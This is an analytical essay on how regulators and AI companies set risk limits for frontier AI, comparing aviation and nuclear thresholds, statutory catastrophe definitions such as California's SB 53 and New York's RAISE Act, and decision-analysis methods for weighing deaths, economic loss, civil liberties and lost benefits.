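# Weighing deaths, economic loss, civil liberties and lost benefits when setting risk limits for frontier AI

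## What a risk tolerance for frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2024 these included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which later systems have since overtaken. Many of the abilities that make these systems useful also make them dangerous. A model that helps chemists develop medicines might help a terrorist develop a toxin, and one that finds flaws in software might help a criminal attack a power grid. Researchers also worry that a system could escape human control and do large-scale harm by itself.

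In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A company that releases a frontier model accepts some risk, even if no one has written down how much. An organisation's or society's risk tolerance is the level of risk it is willing to accept. A risk threshold states that level as an explicit limit on the probability and severity of harm, though some writers use the two terms interchangeably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, where the hard part is choosing X and Y.

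AI companies still mostly use capability thresholds, rather than risk tolerances, to decide whether a risk is acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. It is a convenient stand-in for risk because testers can measure what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate how many people it will hurt. But the harm also depends on how many malicious people can access the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

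A risk threshold can be used to set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose setting the risk threshold first. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI system's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a regulator will tolerate an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. Using the risk model, analysts estimate the increase at 1 in 50,000 for a system that can only summarise textbooks, and at 1 in 2,000 for one that can also correct mistakes in laboratory work. The capability threshold then lies between the two, and safeguards for the more able system must cut its added risk at least fivefold.

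### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have had numerical limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts possible failures of aircraft systems by severity and sets lower probability limits for the more severe ones. A "major" failure, which might cause physical distress and significantly reduce safety margins, should have an average probability on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour or less. The limit falls to 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and to 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

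The one-in-a-billion figure comes from aircraft accident rates in the 1970s. According to *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, in the magazine Vertical, there were about four accidents per million hours of operation worldwide. Engineers attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours, and set a target of fewer than one per 10 million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness's website, the last step was to assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and to divide the target equally among them. The limit therefore depends on an accident record, a chosen improvement on it, and a round number of failure conditions. Frontier AI has no comparable record to start from. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure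 is, and a design that meets the numerical guideline may still need other evidence of safety.

British nuclear regulation sets two limits on risk. In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For workers the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. Between these limits the risk is tolerable, but the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, this means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The scheme goes back to HSE (1988), guidelines that the Health and Safety Executive wrote because Sir Frank Layfield called for them in his report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

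An old plant that exceeds even the upper limit may keep running for a time if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk.

The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. Koessler and colleagues, and later Ziosi and colleagues, give the British limits "per plant-year", but ONR states them per person per year. A risk of 1 in a million per year to each person living near a power station may amount to very few expected deaths. Companies offer frontier AI worldwide, and the same risk to each of the world's roughly eight billion people would amount to about 8,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator that copied the nuclear figure would therefore be accepting many more expected deaths. Partly for this reason, regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

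How strict a limit should be also depends on which harms it covers. The FAA used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 it replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total permitted risk about the same. By the same reasoning, a limit that covers only AI-assisted biological attacks should be stricter than one that covers every death AI might cause.

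### The case for risk thresholds, and its weak point

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that thresholds directly address harm to outsiders, since most of the people a frontier model might hurt don't profit from it. It also helps to set the limit in advance, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge the estimated risk acceptable, however high it is.

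Common units are a further advantage. If a company estimates both cyber and biological risks in expected deaths or dollars, it can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm, whereas capability thresholds that different teams have set separately may permit much more risk in one area than in another. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would give this benefit even without a threshold. The threshold adds a link between the estimate and a decision, so that nobody can commission an estimate and then ignore it. It also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribed particular ones might soon be out of date. However, the regulator then has to check each company's estimates case by case.

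Those estimates are the weak point of a threshold, because there have been few incidents to learn from. Analysts must rely on risk models and expert judgment, which are least reliable for rare disasters and useless for dangers nobody has thought of. The information they need is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A threshold can make the estimates worse, because a company whose model is over the limit can lower the estimate instead of reducing the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and dividing the question among them, so that one person estimates how far a model helps someone devise a biological attack, another how far it helps in acquiring the agent, and so on up to its release. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the result, but the shortage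 of data remains.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its developers can't foresee all the consequences or fairly answer for them. Koessler and colleagues accept this point, but take it as a reason to specify which harms count. A regulator might, for example, count harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but not the losses of workers whom AI displaces.

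They conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Until risk estimates improve, they say, a risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them. Ideally, regulators would set the risk threshold, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. This seems right but incomplete. Bad estimates are a good reason not to apply a threshold mechanically, but they don't remove the need to decide how much harm is acceptable, because companies already decide this tacitly each time they release a model.

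### What has to be traded off

Regulators have set numerical risk tolerances in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some start from the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Most seem to have copied another industry or country. A few, notably in shipping, have tried to weigh costs and benefits systematically. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this last approach because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Weighing costs and benefits involves three normative tradeoffs that data cannot settle.

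Setting a risk tolerance involves a trade-off between harm and benefit. The more good an activity does, the more risk it can justify, but someone has to decide how much more. Shipping regulators estimated how much benefit society gets from flying for each death it accepts, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit. They then applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a fundamental scientific discovery may earn its discoverer almost nothing.

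Precautions also take money, time and effort. A regulator can allow for this by setting a looser limit. Under the British nuclear scheme, regulators instead keep an upper limit that doesn't depend on these burdens, and weigh them only for risks below it.

The remaining tradeoff arises because risk estimates are so rough that any limit will sometimes allow a model that goes on to do serious harm and sometimes block one that would have been safe. A stricter limit makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common. A regulator who is more worried about the first will add a margin of safety, and Koessler and colleagues think this margin should be wider for grave and irreversible harms, such as deaths, than for injuries.

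### Deaths, money, liberties and lost benefits

Setting a limit for frontier AI requires weighing four consequences: deaths, economic loss, loss of civil liberties, and lost benefits, meaning the good that AI would have done without a restriction or delay. The first three can result from either AI or the limits placed on it. Holding a model back might prevent an epidemic, but it might also delay a treatment that the model would have helped to find. Criminals could use AI to steal a great deal of money, and a strict limit could also cost the economy a great deal. Governments can threaten civil liberties by using AI for surveillance, but enforcing a limit may also mean watching what people do with their computers.

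Decision analysts call each measured dimension of the consequences, such as the number of deaths or dollars lost, an attribute. A value tradeoff is how much of one attribute someone would give up for a stated gain on another. Some people doubt that such tradeoffs make sense for consequences this different, which they call incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. (Some philosophers use the word to mean that they cannot be compared at all.) Ziosi and colleagues observe that economic, physical, societal and rights-based harms "may seem incommensurable" when a developer tries to combine them into one judgment about a model. They also leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

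Governments routinely trade off deaths against money. The value of a statistical life is the money a population would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay $100 each, on average, to lower their own chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. One fewer of them would be expected to die, and together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

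The US Department of Transportation (DOT) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The health department's central figure for 2026 is $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). At DOT's figure, an economic loss of $1 billion weighs as much as about 70 expected deaths. Across the health department's range, the equivalent is about 47 to 152 deaths. This is the best-studied of the tradeoffs that an AI risk limit would need, yet the top of the official range is more than three times the bottom.

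The figure comes from choices about small risks, such as whether to buy a smoke detector, and does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Using it for a disaster that might kill millions goes far beyond the evidence. But if a harm is given no money value, it counts for nothing in an analysis that adds up dollars. *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports, for example, that in January 2026 the EPA announced it would stop putting a money value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles because the estimates were too uncertain.

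The value of a statistical life does not provide a rate for trading deaths against surveillance. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods that score each option on several attributes and weight the scores, could in principle provide one. Ziosi and colleagues list it as an option for decisions about frontier AI, along with cost-benefit analysis, which they think works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to measure. They call the suitability of all these techniques for frontier AI "largely untested".

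One member of the family, multi-attribute utility theory, combines consequences on several attributes into a single score that also reflects the decision-maker's attitude to risk. It grew out of the theory of rational choice between gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa extended that theory to outcomes with several attributes and worked out how to ask people about the tradeoffs they would make.

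## Tradeoffs already implied by AI laws and company policies

Some AI laws and company policies already define the worst harms by a number of casualties or a sum of money. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the text). Dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured.

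The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model does one of the things listed. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. It can also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A thousand unconnected frauds costing $2 million each would not count, even though the losses would total $2 billion.

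An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 and the dollar threshold at the same $1 billion. Legislators later cut the casualty threshold to 50 and kept the dollar threshold, which doubled the implied value of a casualty from $10 million to $20 million.

New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same harm thresholds as California's law. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes the original bill's "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that it brought some key definitions into line with California's. The text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect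 on January 1, 2027, lowers the casualty threshold to California's 50 and keeps the $1 billion. An older summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), still lists 100 for New York. It also shortens both states' triggers to "deaths", which leaves out serious injuries.

### Company definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most serious risks, sets a much higher bar. A harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Treating these two thresholds as equivalent implies roughly $100 million per casualty, but the wording is too vague to give a precise figure. Thresholds of $200 billion and 9,000 people would give about $22 million per casualty, while $900 billion and 2,000 people would give $450 million.

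OpenAI uses a second definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. This definition covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. OpenAI (2026) still calls its April 2025 Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore uses two ratios of dollars to deaths, which differ by a factor of about five.

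xAI has changed its figures too. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, focuses on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) was quoting California's definition instead.

Other companies give no figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that developers share no standard quantitative definition. It cites the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies,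 which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts, defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on a comparable scale.

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person | Source |
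|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million | OpenAI |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | About £10 million to £100 million | Frontier Model Forum |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | AGORA |
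| RAISE Act, final version | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | New York State Senate |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million | OpenAI |
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million | California Assembly |
| RAISE Act, original version | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million | TechRepublic |
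| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | $10 million | xAI |
| MIT expert study | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | $100,000 | MIT |

The highest ratio is about a thousand times the lowest. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which is between the $10 million and $20 million that the laws and bills imply, but this may be a coincidence. The state figures also cover serious injuries, which regulators normally value at much less than a death.

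### Why "or" does not set a price

These ratios are not prices that anyone has put on a life, because each definition joins its two figures with "or", and either figure is enough on its own. Under California's law, an incident can count as catastrophic if it causes 51 casualties or $1.1 billion in damage, but this doesn't imply that either is worse or that they are equally bad. Similarly, a school might send a child home for a temperature above 38°C or for vomiting twice without considering the two equally bad.

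California's law has separate triggers for casualties and property damage, whereas someone trading off the two harms would add them up. An AI-enabled attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither trigger. If the law traded casualties for money at $20 million each, the deaths would count as $800 million and the whole attack as $1.7 billion, well above the dollar trigger. Yet an attack that seriously injured 51 people and damaged no property would qualify.

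The definitions also don't distinguish between incidents above the threshold. An incident with 51 deaths and one with 500,000 both count as catastrophic, so a regulator couldn't use the law to decide whether to accept another $5 billion in costs to avoid a 1% chance of the larger one.

The ratios may be weak evidence of what the drafters thought. If they meant both triggers to mark about equally bad outcomes, the ratio reflects how they weighed one harm against the other. But they could easily have had other reasons for the numbers, such as setting the dollar figure high enough to exclude ordinary data breaches. The numbers are round, and California halved one without changing the other, which suggests that nobody was trying to maintain a fixed ratio.

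### Civil liberties and lost benefits

Neither state's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm to civil liberties. An AI system that let an employer or a police force track millions of people would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless it also led to casualties or property damage in one of the listed ways. Both states exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so lawful federal surveillance would not count even if it led to such harm.

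Documents that companies have written with EU rules in mind go further. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", which includes interfering in elections and undermining democratic processes. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and does not yet estimate the severity and probability of harm, as it does for the other three categories (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control). xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists fundamental rights, alongside public health and safety, among the interests that a severe risk may affect. Neither framework specifies how much damage to rights would be as bad as a given number of deaths. These provisions also concern liberties that AI might erode, not those that people might lose if a limit on AI were enforced.

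None of the definitions includes lost benefits. The California legislature does discuss AI's benefits in the findings that precede its definition, where it mentions advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science, and calls for balancing AI's benefits against its risks.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to actually weighing benefits against risks. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If their decision rests largely on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report. Anthropic does not specify a unit for the benefits or a rate at which they offset harm, so outsiders who read its reasoning can't check whether it weighed two models the same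 way.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A risk threshold combines a severity with a probability. SB 53 defines how severe a catastrophic harm must be, but describes the required probability only as "foreseeable and material". The law lets large developers choose their own thresholds, though they must publish a framework describing those thresholds and how they respond to them. A state department must review some of the law's definitions every year, including that of a frontier model but not that of catastrophic risk.

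The EU takes a similar approach but more explicitly asks companies to make a decision. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the Code's fourth commitment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories must write their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", use them to determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing or selling it.

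For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers according to what they can do. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats. OpenAI then judges whether its safeguards are sufficient for that tier, allowing a margin of safety, and records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It considers "the scale and probability of harm", but doesn't state what probability of 50 deaths would be too high.

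*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had set one. On the criteria for defining a tolerance, Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Meta led because it described outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud, but it attached no figures to them. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the risk or the harm.

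The scores call for some caution. All the authors did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped one of the twelve companies write its framework. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them had led. It was modelled on industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so a low score partly measures how far AI companies are from that ideal. They graded the companies' documents, not their conduct, and some of the documents have since changed, including Anthropic's. The finding about missing numbers is more reliable than the scores because anyone can check it against the text. Neither OpenAI's 2026 framework nor the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy supplies those numbers.

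Even a company with full marks on Stelling and colleagues' criteria would not have had to compare different kinds of harm. One criterion lets a company set its risk tolerance for cyberattacks in dollars and for biological weapons in deaths, without saying how many dollars of cyber damage are as bad as one death from an epidemic.

Companies do publish numbers for other things. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In August 2025, xAI's "risk acceptance criterion" required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That seems right, since nobody has shown how a MASK score translates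 into a chance of deaths or damage.

The Frontier Model Forum says numerical risk estimates are scarce partly because there is little historical data. It adds that determining acceptable tradeoffs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse", which is a fair reason for companies not to decide alone.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would require an office of the Department of Financial Services to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would consult academics, civil society and developers, and review its rules every year. The bill does not define "unreasonable", so the office would have to decide how large a chance of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is too much.

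### How experts rated the chance of catastrophe

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland tried to estimate the probabilities that the laws leave out. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They considered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy.

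The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations carry on as they are. With cost-effective precautions, five would remain above 10%: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; and the centralisation of power. The researchers warn against adding the probabilities because the categories overlap.

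The study counts far more kinds of harm as catastrophic than the state laws do. Its experts placed the centralisation of power and false information among the five most severe risks, and either could do immense damage to democracy without triggering SB 53. Under the study's definition, a collapse of democratic norms or of privacy can be catastrophic even without deaths or financial loss.

This breadth makes the 10% figures hard to use for setting a limit. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, a million deaths would equal a loss of $14.2 trillion, 142 times the study's $100 billion threshold. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. The 10% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment might therefore reflect almost entirely financial losses, while the 10% for weapons might include a substantial chance of a million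 deaths. MIT notes that most established frameworks for governing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is plainly true for a million deaths, but whether it is true for a $100 billion loss depends on what society would gain by running the risk and how it weighs money against lives.

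## Choosing the harms to count and how to measure them

Before weighing harms, a regulator has to decide which ones to count. Decision analysts list what the decision-maker cares about and then choose an attribute to measure each item. For frontier AI, the list might include deaths, stolen money, AI-enabled attacks, thefts of AI models, new surveillance, and medicines that arrive late.

Some of these are ends, which matter in themselves, and others are means, which matter because of what they lead to. The theft of a model matters because the thieves could remove its safeguards and use it to kill people, while most people need no further reason to care about the deaths. A capability threshold also limits a means, since a model's knowledge of toxins matters only because of the harm it could lead to.

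A regulator that scores both an end, such as preventing deaths, and a means to it, such as preventing attacks, counts the same harm twice. Suppose it gives one penalty point for each death and two for each attack. Policy A would lead to one attack that kills 100 people, and policy B to ten attacks that kill nine people each. Policy A gets 102 points and policy B gets 110, so the regulator would choose A, even though ten more people would die than under B.

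The regulator might still have another reason to mind attacks, such as the fear they spread. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual from Britain's Department for Communities and Local Government, gives a test for this, using the example of a drug company choosing between two compounds. They have the same cost and expected profit, but one would meet a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it must value meeting medical need for some reason besides money, and can legitimately count both profit and medical need. Likewise, the regulator can imagine two policies with the same deaths, losses, surveillance and delay, but different numbers of attacks. If the number still matters, the regulator should work out why and measure that directly.

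### Tests for a good set of attributes

A good set of attributes is complete, meaning it covers everything important to the decision. California's definition of catastrophic risk would be incomplete as a basis for setting AI limits because it leaves out civil liberties and lost benefits. The set should also contain nothing redundant. Analysts check for double counting and for attributes on which all the options do equally well, which can't affect the ranking. The manual advises caution about dropping these attributes because someone may later propose an option that does better or worse on them.

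A complete list of criteria can be very long. According to the manual, lists typically have six to twenty criteria, though a decision on where to put a nuclear waste facility may have more than a hundred. Each added criterion makes more work for the assessors and makes the analysis harder to explain.

Each attribute must also be measurable, even if only by expert judgment. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005), Keeney and Gregory say attributes should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Harm to society" is ambiguous, because two assessors could give the same event very different scores. A count of deaths is direct, but it is operational only if someone can estimate how many deaths each policy would cause.

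### Preferential independence

The simplest way to combine attributes is an additive value model, which for the four consequences considered here would be:

V = w₁v₁(deaths) + w₂v₂(economic loss) + w₃v₃(liberties) + w₄v₄(delay)

Each v converts a level of the attribute into a score from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and each w is a weight. The formula works only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, which means that the choice between two options never depends on the level of any attribute on which they are equal. For example, someone who prefers 100 deaths and a $50 billion loss to 200 deaths and a $20 billion loss when AI is available immediately should have the same preference when both options also involve a two-year delay.

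The manual uses the example of a trifle, a layered dessert, to show how this can fail. How much someone enjoys a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up a score for each ingredient won't predict which trifle they like best.

Monitoring and delay could cause a similar problem for AI. Suppose a regulator considers only the next two years. If a new model is released immediately, someone might accept $50 billion in economic losses to avoid general monitoring of how people use it. If the release is delayed by two years, there would be no private use to monitor during that period, and the same person might accept only $5 billion. The value of avoiding monitoring then depends on the length of the delay, so no fixed set of weights can represent this person's preferences.

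As a quick test, the manual suggests checking whether assessors can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on the others. This could miss the problem, because assessors can score general monitoring as worst and no monitoring as best without knowing the length of the delay, even though the delay changes how much the difference between them matters. The manual suggests merging the two criteria, or rejecting any option that falls below a minimum level on one of them. Here it is easier to redefine the liberties attribute as the monitoring that applies for five years after the model becomes available, so that a delay postpones the monitored period without shortening it.

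Someone might also say that monitoring is more acceptable when many lives are at stake because it could prevent attacks. This is consistent with preferential independence because it is a prediction about what monitoring would achieve, and the score for deaths already includes the lives saved.

### Natural, proxy and constructed scales

Some harms have a natural scale, such as the number of deaths or dollars lost. For others, analysts use a proxy, which *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) defines as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. Months of delay, for example, are a proxy for lost benefits. They are easy to count, but judging how bad a month of delay is requires estimating what AI would have done in that month. Two people with the same values could weight the delay differently because one expects more from AI.

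If a harm has neither a natural unit nor a good proxy, analysts can write a constructed scale, which describes a set of levels. Numbering the levels from 0 to 4 puts them in order but doesn't make the steps equal. An additive model must use an interval scale, on which a gap of 40 points matters exactly twice as much as a gap of 20, so someone has to judge how large each step is. This can be necessary even with natural units. In the manual's example of office space, extra area is worth less once a room is big enough.

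### What a ranking of drug harms left out

In 2010 David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips used these methods to rank drugs by the harm they do in the UK. A group of experts scored each drug on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others, and combined the scores using swing weights. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful, ahead of heroin and crack.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) argued in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* that even a perfect ranking of drugs by harm wouldn't be enough for a government to decide which drugs to ban. One reason is that it leaves out benefits, such as the enjoyment people get from alcohol, which is part of why alcohol is legal.

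Their deeper objection is that governments choose between policies rather than drugs. The ranking would help if a government could abolish all the harm from one drug and had to choose which. But banning alcohol would not abolish its harms and could add new ones, as it did in the United States in the 1920s. Some harms also come from the law itself. For example, small illegal methamphetamine laboratories pollute their surroundings, which would stop if the drug were legal.

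Caulkins and colleagues also faulted the arithmetic, because the experts had mostly measured harm to users per person but harm to others in total. Tobacco scored 26 and the sedative GHB scored 19, even though Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users.

The criteria also failed the test of preferential independence, because how much one harm matters depends on the others. A drug that caused dependence but no other harm would be no worse than water, and a deadly drug that nobody wanted would, like arsenic, rarely be a social problem. A drug that is both addictive and deadly is much worse than the sum of the two scores suggests. An index of AI models could make the same mistake by adding a score for dangerous abilities to a score for the number of users. It might give middling scores to both a dangerous model kept in a laboratory and a harmless one with a billion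 users, although the main threat is a dangerous model that many people can use.

Nutt replied that the analysis "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful", quoted in Science 2.0's *David Nutt drug harm scale revisited*. He noted that politicians already reduce a drug's harms to a single point on a scale whenever they classify it. That is a fair defence of measuring harm systematically, but it doesn't answer the objection about benefits.

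A newer American ranking, *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (Broman et al., 2026), fixes only some of these problems. At a two-day meeting run by Phillips, 17 experts scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria. This time they took the number of users into account when scoring harm to users, but the study left benefits for future work. It also added legal consequences, such as imprisonment, as a harm of the drug, so a drug can rank higher because police arrest its users. Using a high score to justify prohibition would therefore be circular, since prohibition causes some of the harm being scored.

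Some harms may also be counted twice, because crime is one criterion and the economic cost criterion includes the cost of crime, police and prisons. The experts gave the highest weights, 8.1 out of 100 each, to economic cost and deaths directly caused by taking the drug. Broman and colleagues report that they could raise the weight on those deaths to 15 before the order of the top four drugs changed. That is reassuring about the weights, but changing them can't show how the results would differ if the experts had scored a benefit they left out.

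Caulkins and colleagues proposed replacing a ranking with a table that has a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the current law and one under a different law. Policymakers would weigh the columns themselves. A regulator can use the same layout for AI, with a row for each proposed limit and one for no limit, and the table also needs a column for benefits. The regulator can then add weights or leave them out.

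### Defining deaths, losses and delay

Even a count of deaths requires several choices. According to the British manual, government analysis normally considers the national interest, but an AI-assisted epidemic would cross borders, and a regulator that counted only its own citizens would tolerate more risk than one that counted everyone. The regulator must also choose how many years to cover, because a model released today could contribute to an attack many years later. Finally, it must decide whether to count future people. If a disaster killed everyone alive, a count of deaths would leave out all the people who would otherwise have been born, and philosophers disagree about whether their absence is a further loss.

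Economic loss can overlap with deaths and with lost benefits, so the same harm may be counted twice. Estimates of the cost of an epidemic sometimes include a money value for the people who died. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, 10,000 deaths would add $142 billion to the economic loss, and those deaths would be counted again in the death toll. Similarly, if a delay in releasing AI slows economic growth, the lost output should count as either an economic loss or a lost benefit, but not both.

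Lost benefits depend on what would have happened otherwise. If a rival were going to release an equally capable model in a month, holding one company's model back for two years would delay public access to that level of capability by only a month, and would also prevent less harm than it seemed to.

Delaying a benefit is different from losing it permanently. Suppose AI would help to discover a treatment that saves 5,000 lives a year. If a restriction delayed the discovery by two years, 10,000 more people would die. If the restriction meant that nobody ever developed the treatment, 5,000 more people would die every year until someone found an alternative.

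### Measuring damage to civil liberties

The Dutch government rates damage to democracy on the same kind of scale as deaths and costs. Its scoring guide, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), comes from a network of research institutes and government bodies, including the country's two intelligence services. Analysts write a scenario for each threat, such as a flood or a cyberattack, and score its impact on 18 criteria, each with five classes from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). Separate criteria cover deaths, costs and damage to the democratic rule of law.

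The criterion for loss of territory shows how the analysts build a scale. A flood that makes 500 square kilometres unusable for two weeks falls in class B, and one that makes the same area unusable for more than half a year falls in class D. The score rises by one class if the area has more than 1,000 people per square kilometre.

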